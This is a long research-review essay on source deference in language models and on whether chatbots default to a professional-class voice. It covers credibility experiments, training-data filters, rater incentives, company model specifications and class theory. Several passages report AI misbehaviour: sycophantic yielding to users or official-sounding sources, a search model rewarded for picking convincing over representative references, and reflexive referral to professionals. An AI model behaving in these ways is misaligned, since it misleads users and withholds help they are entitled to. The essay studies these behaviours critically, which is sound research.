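GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 almost never gave up a correct answer because of a note in which the user claimed expertise, but they often did when a note merely described a source as verified. Training a model not to flatter its users evidently does not make it sceptical of other sources. Gemini-3.1-Pro ignored both notes, although the researchers could score only about 77% of its answers. This suggests that a capable model can keep a correct answer despite an official-sounding note.

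Kumar and Chopra found that, in five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and wording with the phrase "verified source" changed the most. The phrase names no institution, so the experiment measures the effect of official-sounding language more than trust in any actual institution. A campaign group could use the same wording as a health agency, and a model that responds to the wording would have no defence against this.

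*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 27 models, most of which relied more on a document's assertions than on a user's. Most also had trouble telling helpful outside information from harmful information. Post-training strengthened the preference for documents, so it is one possible cause.

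In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that the models could answer and added a sentence attributing a wrong option to a source, such as the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. The sources that sounded more credible changed the models' answers far more often than the user's opinion did. The models gave in to the user about as often when told that the user would never see the reply, so trying to please the user is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The most recent models in these experiments were GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and companies have released stronger ones since.

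In another comparison, half the suggestions were correct and half were wrong. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a credible source, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Both models favoured the credible source, but the gap between the models was much larger than the gap between sources for either model. A company can evidently produce models with very different levels of deference. Because Opus 5 deferred so little, it also rejected many corrections that would have improved its answers.

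These results also qualify the finding that personal credentials hardly matter. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the professor taught the subject of the question, so the title implied relevant knowledge, which it did not in the earlier test with birth dates. Together with the weak effect of users who call themselves experts, this difference suggests that models give weight to expertise when it fits the question and someone other than the user appears to have it.

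Models also respond to a source's track record when they are given one. Shapira and colleagues described an otherwise anonymous source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed it more often as the stated accuracy rose. This supports the view that models treat a source partly as evidence. But the National Toxicology Program and the American Academy of Pediatrics have no such accuracy rates, and a model asked about fluoride and IQ has to weigh one against the other. Tests that compare a textbook with a friend, or a registry with a social media user, cannot predict which institution the model would follow.

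## How the preference for institutions gets into a model

A model can acquire a preference for institutions at any stage, from training on text to retrieving web pages. Researchers know much more about what developers put into each stage than about how that stage changes the weight a model gives to a source's name.

### The text a model learns from

In 2023 the Washington Post's *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI like ChatGPT sound smart* ranked the sites in C4, a cleaned copy of part of the public web that Google and Meta used to train earlier models. Google's patent database came first and Wikipedia second. Five of the ten largest were news sites, including those of the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Guardian*, and another belonged to PLOS, a publisher of scientific journals.

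Even so, the patent database supplied less than 0.5% of the text, and most of the rest came from millions of small sites. The amount of text from a source also doesn't explain why a model would treat that source as reliable. A model could be trained on a million newspaper articles and learn to imitate them without learning to treat newspapers as more reliable than other sources.

An experiment with arbitrary tags suggests how a model could learn that too. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model on statements about who various made-up names referred to. Each statement carried one of two tags, whose meaning was never explained to the model. Statements with one tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the other did not. The researchers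 then trained the model on new tagged statements without matching questions and answers. The model made more use of the new statements that carried the previously reliable tag.

The words "according to the CDC" could work like the experiment's reliable tag. If claims that follow those words usually match the rest of the training text, ordinary training may teach a model to rely on the agency's name. But claims can match other text without being true, as when fifty newspapers repeat a mistaken press release from the agency. The experiment used artificial tags and a small model, so it shows that this kind of learning is possible but not how much of a commercial chatbot's deference comes from it.

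### Filters that score pages

Developers discard most of the web pages they collect, and they need an automatic way to decide which ones are worth keeping. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described OpenAI's method for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained a classifier, a small program that sorts text, to tell ordinary web pages from a reference collection of Wikipedia articles, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The classifier gave each page a score, s, from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the collection. OpenAI then made a random draw for each page, weighted so that:

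probability of keeping the page = 1 ÷ (2 − s)⁹

A page that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance of staying in the training data, compared with about 2.6% for a page that scored 0.5 and about 0.2% for one that scored 0. The classifier scored pages by their wording and could not check whether their claims were true, so an angry but accurate letter about fluoride could easily have scored below a polished article that was wrong.

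In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers to test whose writing this kind of filter keeps. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Its scores for professional news outlets did not correspond to the outlets' factual reliability. The students had no professional standing, so the study concerns the style that the filter treats as high quality. It is evidence for a class slant in the training text, but only indirect evidence for deference to institutions.

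Newer filters define quality differently. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had a Llama model score several hundred thousand web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a classifier to copy its scores. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more removed about 92% of the text. A model trained on the rest did better on tests of school and university knowledge, and its score on one set of science questions rose from 46% to 57%. The researchers focused the scoring instructions on school-level material to avoid filling the collection with research abstracts. This filter could keep a clear page by a retired chemistry teacher while removing a health agency's press release.

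*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) moved further away from credentialed sources. Its classifier's examples of good text were popular posts from a Reddit forum where volunteers explain things in simple terms, and instructions and answers, many of them written by GPT-4. The filter is partly circular because one model's writing helps select the text that the next model learns from. If GPT-4's answers tended to cite official bodies in a measured tone, the filter would favour web pages that do the same. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens.

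### From crowd workers to doctors

OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors to compare answers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that these raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Few general raters know enough toxicology to judge whether 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per litre is safe. A rater who wants to check will probably look up a health agency's position and then give the better rating to the answer that matches it. A model can therefore learn deference to institutions from raters who were only trying to be accurate.

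*WebGPT* (2021), by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a related problem with an experimental model that searched the web and cited what it found. The paper warns that the method gave the model an incentive to choose references that raters would find convincing, even when those references did not represent the evidence fairly. Raters would probably find a page with a government logo convincing.

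Developers have since turned to specialists for many of these judgements. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote scoring guides for 5,000 conversations. The guides contain 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Another model marks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the reply's total points divided by the maximum it could have earned.

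Here is an invented example. A parent asks whether fluoridated water is safe for a small child. The physicians give 7 points for explaining that the evidence about IQ concerns higher exposure and 5 points for asking the child's age, and they take off 6 points for advice to stop giving the child tap water. A reply that explains the evidence but also gives the bad advice scores:

(7 − 6) ÷ (7 + 5) = 0.08

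For *PRBench* (2025), the data company Scale AI recruited 182 professionals in law and finance, who wrote similar guides containing 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks. HealthBench and PRBench are tests, but developers can also use such guides to train a model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where a judge model scored each answer against a checklist and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting model did better on HealthBench than one trained on a single overall rating.

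Professional scoring guides give credentialed people direct influence over a model's answers, which is close to what the class critics allege. But that influence may not produce deference. A model trained on the physicians' criteria could learn the evidence on fluoride and explain it without mentioning any authority. It might even become harder to sway with an official-sounding name, because it would be more confident in its own answer. The effect depends partly on what the guides reward, for example whether a criterion gives points for citing the CDC or for stating the dose at which researchers found harm.

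A scoring guide also awards points for matching the physicians' value judgments, such as how much space a reply should give to consent, just as it does for matching their medical knowledge.

### What the written rules say about authority

The companies' written rules can enter training the same way the ratings do. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses its constitution to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. A sentence in the constitution about experts can therefore affect which of two answers the training rewards.

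Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude's confidence in a claim should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also says that Claude should disagree with experts when there is good reason to, and that giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy is a breach of honesty. These clauses date from the January 2026 text and were still there in June. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, several of which favoured deferring to credentialed professionals. One was to choose the response that gave the least impression of medical authority, and another was to send people with legal questions to a lawyer.

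On fluoride and IQ, a model that followed the newer clauses would not repeat the American Academy of Pediatrics' view that the concern is simply false, because the National Toxicology Program's review gives the concern some support at higher exposures. But the clauses leave much to the model's judgement. An expert body's opinion is itself evidence, and a model could almost never find good enough reason to disagree with it. Under the constitution, Claude should also be wary of promoting its own views, since it talks to so many people at once, and a cautious model might therefore just report the agencies' positions. Anthropic may add more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, and these could settle such questions in practice.

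OpenAI's rules gave sources a more prominent role. The October 2025 Model Spec summed up objectivity as fairly representing "significant viewpoints from reliable sources" (OpenAI, 2025). This phrase concerns which views belong in an answer at all, whereas Anthropic's clause concerns how confident a model should be in a claim. OpenAI's phrase therefore matters more to someone with a good argument and no institution behind it. Suppose a retired statistician finds an error in a fluoride study and posts the correction on a personal blog. The correction counts under Anthropic's clause if it is sound, but a model following OpenAI's phrase would first have to decide whether the blog is a reliable source. OpenAI's fuller wording does not strictly exclude views that lack such sources, because it asks the model to describe significant views, "particularly" those that reliable sources support.

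The 2025 document also contains a test for partiality that resembles the source experiments. In one example, a user asks the model to grade the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem twice, once under the name Mike and once under Maria. OpenAI counts any difference in the marks as a violation, because the model should consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. If the names were a university and a campaign group, applying the rule would mean deciding whether the source is relevant context. It clearly isn't for a proof, since every step is on the page, but readers of a report on how many children in a town have tooth decay cannot check the count, so they can use the name of whoever did the counting to help judge it.

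The two companies also differ on when to send people to a professional. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should give information on medical, legal and financial questions but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals, and include a short disclaimer. Anthropic warns that a model taught always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the user's needs. A model that constantly refers people to professionals gives the impression that only licensed people can judge the matter, even though telling someone to see a dentist is different from believing a claim because a dentist made it.

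OpenAI's October 2026 revision kept the objectivity rule, and neither Mowshowitz's commentary nor Infobae's summary of the changes mentions a new rule on which sources count as reliable. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. This would rule out a secret instruction to favour one party, but it might not rule out an instruction to rely on health agencies, because OpenAI's definition of objectivity already favours reliable sources.

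Rules can also push a model the other way, as when xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

The effect of these documents is hard to find in the models' measured behaviour. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access Claude models, yet Claude Sonnet 5 followed credible-sounding sources, right or wrong, far more often than Claude Opus 5 did. Sonnet 5's behaviour is hard to reconcile with a demand for calibrated belief, and models covered by the same document can evidently differ widely in how much they defer. GPT-5.4 also often deferred to an unnamed "verified source", although under OpenAI's rules answers should be based on evidence.

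Both companies expect gaps between their rules and their models' behavior. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the document, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the October revision. The rules are therefore better evidence of what the companies would defend in public than of why a model trusts an agency.

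### Search rankings and licensed news

When a chatbot searches the web, the search engine ranks the sources before the model receives them. Google has outside raters assess samples of its results, and its guidelines set a higher standard for pages that could affect a person's health, money or safety. On these subjects, the raters look for expertise, a good reputation and agreement with well-established expert consensus where it exists. Google uses the ratings to decide whether a change to its ranking system is an improvement, not to rank individual pages. A search for fluoride and IQ can therefore favour official pages even if the model itself has no preference for them.

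Models may weigh web pages differently from search engines. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models real web pages that disagreed about contentious questions. The models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. This seems to conflict with the strong preferences for named institutions found in other experiments. One explanation is that a name such as "Civil Registry" stands out beside a bare table, whereas a web page contains a lot of other text that can affect the model's response. If so, much of the preference for institutions in a product with search may come from the search ranking, and less from the model.

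Licensing deals are another way for some publishers' work to reach a model's answers. OpenAI agreed to license part of the Associated Press's archive in July 2023, then signed deals with the German publisher Axel Springer that December and with News Corp, owner of the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*, in May 2024. The Axel Springer agreement lets ChatGPT summarise the company's articles, including some behind a paywall, with links to the originals. It also lets OpenAI use the articles in training. Adweek's *Leaked Deck Reveals How OpenAI Is Pitching Publisher Partnerships* (2024) reported that OpenAI had also offered its partners priority placement in chat conversations.

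These deals favour established publishers more than any one political side. The agreements Meta announced in December 2025 included CNN and *Le Monde* but also Fox News and the *Daily Caller*. A local blogger who attends every council meeting on fluoridation is unlikely to get such a contract, whatever their politics. A large archive and a legal department that can sue make a publisher a more attractive partner, so the preference may have little to do with trust.

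Publishers have also made licences more important by closing their sites to AI companies. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the instructions that websites give to automated crawlers. In about a year, restrictions came to cover at least 5% of all the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. A company that respects these restrictions and does not pay for a licence would have less established journalism in its training text. This could weaken the model's preference for institutions at that stage, even if contracts with publishers strengthened it at another.

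A licensing deal does not guarantee that a chatbot uses the publisher's work well. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner, Hearst, had a licensing agreement with OpenAI. The study did not test whether licensed outlets appear more often in ordinary answers, which would require comparing the same outlets before and after they signed deals.

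### Which stage matters most

Khan and colleagues provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison of training stages. Two of the models in their study came from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, so their pretraining used the same filtered text. Meta had trained one to follow instructions, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained the other on reasoning written by its own model, R1. The two models showed markedly different source preferences, so post-training can substantially change a model's preferences.

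The comparison does not identify which part of post-training is responsible. The preferences may also have originated in R1's pretraining text and passed from R1 to the DeepSeek version.

Bulk text probably still has a large influence on which sources a model treats as reputable. Khan and colleagues suggest that models with strong preferences may rank sources so similarly because they share web data. Similar raters, similar rules, or the common practice of training one company's model on another's answers could also produce this agreement.

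A model can also recognise a source's good reputation without acting on it. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, then compared the replies with the models' behaviour when the sources' records conflicted. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between models was 0.77 for the direct questions and 0.59 for behaviour. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it acted on. One reading is that most models learn similar ideas about credibility from pretraining text, and later training determines how much those ideas affect their answers. The experiment cannot confirm this, because all 13 models had already been through post-training.

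Most of the models gave women slightly more credibility than men, whereas earlier studies had found that people tend to favour men. This suggests that the models did not simply copy human habits of trust. Raters or written rules on fairness might have reversed a bias in the training text, although the effect was small and the researchers did not trace its cause.

Late training can change how a model weighs its sources. Schuster and colleagues gave models brief extra training to stop them from trusting a claim more because it appeared twice. This cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and preserved at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences, even for kinds of source that were not in the extra training. A developer could presumably also train a model to give official names less weight, without rebuilding the bulk text. Prompt instructions work less well, since telling models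 to ignore sources mostly failed.

For chatbots that search, changing the model may matter less than changing what it retrieves. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini omitted forums almost entirely, so a good Reddit comment had very little chance of reaching the answer, however fairly the model would have treated it.

Researchers could separate the effects of the earlier stages using models that already exist. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes versions of its OLMo 2 models saved after bulk training and after each main step of post-training, along with the data. The finished versions were among the 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested. Testing the unfinished versions on the same conflicts would show whether the models prefer a civil registry over a social media user before any rater or written rule has influenced them.

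## Is the default voice that of a professional class?

A model with no preference for official sources could still sound like the people who work for them. Critics often mean this when they call the default answer the outlook of a class. They recognise a certain kind of educated office worker in its wording and in its advice to people with problems.

### Four names for educated workers

The term "professional-managerial class" comes from Barbara and John Ehrenreich's *The professional-managerial class* (1977), an essay about why the American left consisted mostly of "middle-class" people. Orthodox Marxists divided society into owners, workers, and a shrinking group of shopkeepers and farmers, but educated employees didn't fit well into any of these groups. The Ehrenreichs treated these employees as a separate class of "salaried mental workers who do not own the means of production". Its main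 function, they argued, is to reproduce capitalist culture and class relations. Teachers and advertising writers do this fairly openly, while engineers do it by designing work that managers can control. By their crude estimate, the class made up 20% to 25% of the US population and the working class 65% to 70%.

The Ehrenreichs thought that a class needs a common place in the economy and a common culture, which includes education, family ties, tastes, work habits and beliefs. A chatbot has no salary or relatives, but it tutors, counsels and writes advertising copy, and the Ehrenreichs' list of the class's occupations includes people who do these jobs. They also thought that the class's interests conflicted with those of the working class. A critic who uses "professional-managerial class" in their sense is therefore claiming both that chatbots sound educated and that this way of talking helps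 to keep the working class subordinate.

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner's "new class" includes many of the same people, but he defined it by what its members know and how they talk. In a 1980 letter to *The New York Review of Books*, he quoted his own description of a "cultural bourgeoisie" whose capital is its control over valuable culture. Its members form a "speech community" that habitually speaks carefully and critically. Gouldner partly admired this habit, but he also blamed it for "stilted convoluted speech" and constant pressure for "expressive discipline", both similar to what people now complain about in chatbots.

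Careful discourse in Gouldner's sense does not fit well with deference, though. According to the review *university and class warfare*, he held that it "subverts all establishments", including the new class's own privileges. A speaker who followed its rules would ask the CDC for its reasons. A chatbot that only reports the CDC's position shares the new class's manner of speaking but lacks its main intellectual virtue, the habit of asking for reasons.

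Pierre Bourdieu's "cultural capital" is a resource, not a group. He distinguished lasting dispositions of mind and body, cultural goods such as books and instruments, and educational qualifications, and thought that people could sometimes convert cultural capital into money. A chatbot can help its user imitate the right dispositions, but it cannot give them qualifications. For example, a hairdresser can use one to write to a bank in the bank's own style.

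In *We Have Never Been Woke* (2024), Musa al-Gharbi, another sociologist, draws on Bourdieu to describe "symbolic capitalists", professionals who work with words, data and ideas instead of physical goods. He argues that they use the language of social justice to compete for status while benefiting from the inequalities they condemn. Their influence on a chatbot could appear in its moral vocabulary as well as its politeness. On the right, Curtis Yarvin's term "the Cathedral" refers to the universities and newspapers that employ many of the same people.

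### Whether it is one class

The main objection is that these people have too little in common. The Marxist writer Alex Callinicos complained in 1983 that the category of white-collar employees was an "extraordinarily heterogeneous collection of jobs", from company executives to nurses and shorthand typists. That category is broader than the Ehrenreichs' class, since they counted clerical workers as working class. But the Ehrenreichs acknowledged that their own class also had a wide range of incomes and fuzzy boundaries. They saw no way to classify registered nurses as a group, because one nurse may do menial bedside work while another supervises hundreds of people.

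The differences persist. In a later essay, *Death of a Yuppie Dream*, the Ehrenreichs described graduates who owed tens of thousands of dollars and were unemployed or working part-time for little more than the minimum wage.

This objection weakens claims about interests most. When a university replaces permanent lecturers with hourly paid ones, the dean and the lecturers want opposite things, so it is hard to see how a chatbot's advice could serve "the class". It weakens claims about style less, because both sides would probably write about the dispute in similar prose. The Ehrenreichs themselves thought a culture could long outlast the economic conditions that produced it.

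### Tone, framing and referral

The charge can be tested once it is split into claims about tone, framing and when a model refers people to professionals. The replies below are invented.

The claim about tone is that default answers are hedged, courteous and procedural. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep the deposit because of a scuffed wall:

> It may be worth reviewing your lease, documenting the condition of the wall and raising the matter with your landlord in writing.

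A decorator might have told the tenant, "That's wear and tear. Ask for your money back." Researchers could ask people in many occupations the same questions and measure whose answers are most like the model's.

The claim about framing is that models treat problems as matters for policy, therapy or compliance. Suppose a warehouse worker says that a supervisor keeps changing the shifts the night before:

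> That sounds stressful. You could check your company's scheduling policy, speak to human resources and set boundaries around your time off.

The reply's advice might all be sensible, but it does not include joining others on the shift in refusing, or looking for another job. One reply can't establish a pattern, so researchers would have to count the remedies in thousands of replies and see which ones models regularly leave out.

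The claim about referral is that models send people to credentialed professionals by default. Suppose someone asks how to write a simple will that leaves everything to a spouse:

> Inheritance law varies by location, so consider consulting a qualified attorney.

To test for deference to professionals, researchers would count how often models refer people to them, and check whether the models also answer the question and whether they ever suggest an experienced person without a licence. This deference is independent of tone, so a blunt model could still send every unhappy worker to human resources.

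### Evidence about the default voice

The most direct evidence comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded the internal activity of three open-weight models as they answered questions as each of 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost. They then recorded the models answering as themselves and measured which characters' activity this default activity most resembled.

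The "generalist" was one of the closest characters in all three models. A facilitator and a moderator were also close in Qwen 3, as were a teacher and a reviewer in Llama 3.3. When the researchers repeated the exercise with personality traits, Llama's default was closest to traits such as patient and diplomatic, and furthest from sarcastic, irreverent and flippant, among others. This fits the claim about tone and sounds a lot like Gouldner's expressive discipline.

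It is weaker evidence about class. The characters furthest from the default were mostly ones like poets, fools and pirates, and a moderator and a pirate don't differ mainly in class. In Gemma 2, a separate dimension ran from characters like the chef and the bartender to ones like the theorist and the ambassador. This is closer to a class contrast, and the default assistant fell between the extremes.

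Lu and colleagues also tested two base models, which are models before post-training. They shifted the base models' internal activity towards the default assistant of the finished versions and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions then mentioned supportive professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, more often and spiritual or religious purposes less often. The link between being helpful and being a professional therefore seems to exist before any rater has scored an answer. It could reflect class, but it could also arise because people who explain in writing how they help strangers are often therapists and consultants.

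If the default voice belonged to educated, well-off people, models might also be better at writing like them. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities about poverty and frugality, and from communities about expensive hobbies such as golf and sailing. They gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text and compared the models' continuations with the originals on 94 measures of style.

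The models adapted only slightly to either group. When the researchers told them the writer's status, they often exaggerated that group's style, using shorter words than poorer writers did or longer words than richer writers did. In a smaller test with longer openings, Gemma came closer to the richer group's style, but the researchers did not test the other models this way.

Some results do not fit the class account. In the Reddit posts, the richer group used a more varied vocabulary and fewer words. All the models used a less varied vocabulary than either group, and GPT-5 and Gemma wrote about twice as much as the people did. Repetitive, long-winded prose may be typical of chatbots rather than of any social class. The models in the study were also continuing other people's posts, which differs from answering a question in their default voice.

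The same limitation applies to a well-known anecdote. In February 2023, after a shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University's office for equity, diversity and inclusion issued a statement urging people to "come together as a community" and promote "a culture of inclusivity". A footnote credited ChatGPT with the first draft, and the office apologised the next day after an outcry. Jacobin's *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine* described the statement as boilerplate, remarkable only for its footnote.

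If so, ChatGPT had learned to write like a university office, or at least to produce a draft that needed little work. Al-Gharbi's account would lead us to expect this moral vocabulary. But the office presumably asked for an official statement, and a model that can write one on request does not necessarily write that way by default. A more revealing test would be to ask for condolence messages without naming a sender, and count how often they mention inclusivity or counselling services rather than prayer or anger.

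Rama and Airoldi (2025), in *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*, examined how chatbots portray people of different classes. They conducted 39 interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika, a companion chatbot, after asking them to play people such as construction workers, hairdressers, computer scientists and humanities professors. The characters' tastes and lifestyles followed regular class patterns. This shows that the models had learned associations between occupation and taste, but it doesn't show which class their default voice resembles. Asking the same interview questions without assigning a role would show which character's answers are closest to the default ones.

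Another study of portrayals, *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that Llama 3.1 70B assigned middle-class status at least 90% of the time to men and women, and to White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. This could reflect a professional-class assumption about what is normal. However, many Americans call both electricians and office managers "middle class", so the label is too broad to settle the matter.

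### Whose opinions and whose questions

An older line of research compares models' opinions with those of social groups. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans. They scored how closely a model's answers matched a group's:

match = 1 − distance ÷ (number of options − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps along the answer scale between the model and the group. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone in the group chooses "a great deal" and the model always chooses the next option, the match is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If the model always chooses "not at all", the match is 0. The researchers averaged these scores over all the questions.

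| Model | Training | Match with incomes under $30,000 | Match with incomes of $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI) | Bulk text only | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-001 (OpenAI) | Tuned to human preferences | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Tuned to human preferences | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21 Labs) | Tuned to human preferences | 0.813 | 0.790 |

The model trained only on bulk text gave answers closer to those of poorer Americans, while text-davinci-003 gave answers closer to those of richer ones. The researchers also found that the answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closer to those of liberal and well-educated people. These groups resembled the raters OpenAI had described in its InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and college-educated. The researchers warned, however, that different people might have rated OpenAI's commercial products.

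This looks like good evidence that post-training gives models a professional-class outlook, and critics can fairly cite it. But the differences between income groups are small, and tuning did not reverse the order in text-davinci-001 or in AI21's model. Also, text-davinci-003 matched both income groups less well than davinci did, so it moved away from rich people's opinions too, just not as far. Income is also only a rough guide to class, since a successful building contractor belongs to the richer group and an indebted graduate may belong to the poorer one. OpenAI and AI21 have long since replaced all these models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

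The people who use chatbots might also influence the voice. For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and Britain and collected 6,482 of their prompts. Participants placed themselves on a social ladder from 1 to 10. Those near the top used chatbots more often and wrote shorter prompts, averaging 18.4 words compared with 27.0 for those near the bottom. The two groups also asked about different things. For example, one person near the bottom asked about the best way to reduce debt, while one near the top asked how long to invest for.

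If developers train models on users' ratings, people who use chatbots more could have more influence on how the models talk. The study didn't test this, because it examined the prompts, not the replies. But its prompts are public, so researchers could send them to current models and check whether the models suggest the same kinds of remedy to someone in debt as to someone with savings. That would test the claim about framing much better than any existing study has.

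The survey also found that people at all levels asked for help with editing, including making an email sound more professional. Some of the professional tone in chatbots' writing comes from such requests. People with little cultural capital may gain the most from it.

### Other explanations for the same voice

A company that fears lawsuits has reason to hedge and to leave definitive advice to lawyers and doctors, as OpenAI's 2025 rules did. If liability explains these referrals, they should be common on medical, legal and financial questions and rare where a bad answer is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. The class account would gain support if models also recommended mediators for quarrels between neighbours over a garden hedge, or career coaches for people bored at work. It would gain more if models regularly left out equally useful people without credentials, such as an experienced neighbour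 or a shop steward.

The default voice could also come from customer service. Call-centre workers are courteous, patient and procedural because their employers require it, and the Ehrenreichs counted service workers as working class. A polite voice can therefore reflect a business's needs rather than the speaker's social position. Zajko, in *Autocompleting inequality* (2025), examined developers' documents and concluded that commercial imperatives were the most important values in how they adjust their models. To test whether class or customer service explains the voice, researchers could tell a model to be blunt. If it dropped the sympathy and softening phrases but still referred the warehouse worker to human resources, customer-service manners could not explain the advice.

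Models may also sound professional because they learned from edited prose, which filters such as GPT-3's favoured. Editors tend to remove slang, anger and personal asides whatever the subject, including in repair manuals, union newspapers and parish newsletters. Researchers could test this explanation by training one small model on texts like these and another on professional journals and policy reports, then giving both the same post-training. If the two models sounded much the same, editing would be the better explanation. The class account would be stronger if one suggested a union meeting where the other suggested a policy review.

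A follower of Gouldner could object that the conventions of edited prose are the new class's way of talking, and that a union newspaper adopts them when it hires an editor. This may be partly right, but it makes the class account very hard to refute, since any careful writing would then count as evidence for it. The account is more useful if its supporters say in advance which features of a text belong to the class and which belong to clear writing in general. The same distinction matters for professional raters, who may reward an answer because it is clear or because it sounds like a colleague.

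Finally, a cautious answer may be cautious because that is accurate. In the constructed fluoride answer, for example, a more confident sentence about IQ would have been wrong. If accuracy explains the hedging, models should hedge more on questions they often get wrong, whatever the subject and whoever made the claim. Researchers could test this with estimates from people whose track records they know, such as a surveyor and a roofer who each estimate how long a roof will last. If both had been right equally often and the model still added more warnings to the roofer's estimate, accuracy could not explain the difference.

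## The criticism from the left

Many left-wing critics worry more about chatbots treating the existing economic order as a given than about their corporate tone. A chatbot could change its tone and keep that assumption. These critics argue that default answers make current arrangements look like common sense and marginalize radical views, and that a few companies decide which institutions a model relies on.

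### Hegemony and common sense

Antonio Gramsci headed the Italian Communist Party when Mussolini's government imprisoned him in 1926. In his prison notebooks he tried to explain why revolution had succeeded in Russia while Italy, after similar protests in Turin's factories, had turned to fascism. Part of his answer was that schools, newspapers and the church helped sustain capitalism, along with force and the ownership of factories, by teaching people that the existing order was natural. Many workers accepted it. He called this hegemony. He thought a quick attack on the state would fail where such institutions were strong, and that revolutionaries would instead need a "war of position", a long effort to build a rival culture.

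In *Gramsci's Nightmare*, Zuckerman (2025) applies this idea to language models. Their training text comes largely from Wikipedia editors, bloggers, journalists and academics, most of them from rich Western countries, and the values of these writers influence the answers everyone else gets. Zuckerman's own blog supplied about 400,000 tokens, or word fragments, of the C4 collection. He cites a colleague's finding that models answer the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, much as people in rich Western countries do. He also describes a Kashmiri colleague who uses ChatGPT for story ideas. ChatGPT writes convincing openings set in London or Paris, but for Srinagar it gives only generic details of a poor country.

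Zuckerman mainly fears a loop in which chatbots write more and more of the web, later models learn from that text, and the same values become harder to dislodge. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes another route, in which people who write and solve problems with chatbots start to adopt the chatbots' usual patterns.

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo found some evidence that models resist change. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes how they gave six chatbots the same policy dilemmas in two versions. For example, in one version a political staffer is considering a new rule that would stop wind turbines while birds migrate, reducing the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. In the other, the rule already exists and the staffer is considering its repeal. Across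 28,800 replies, the chatbots favoured the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new.

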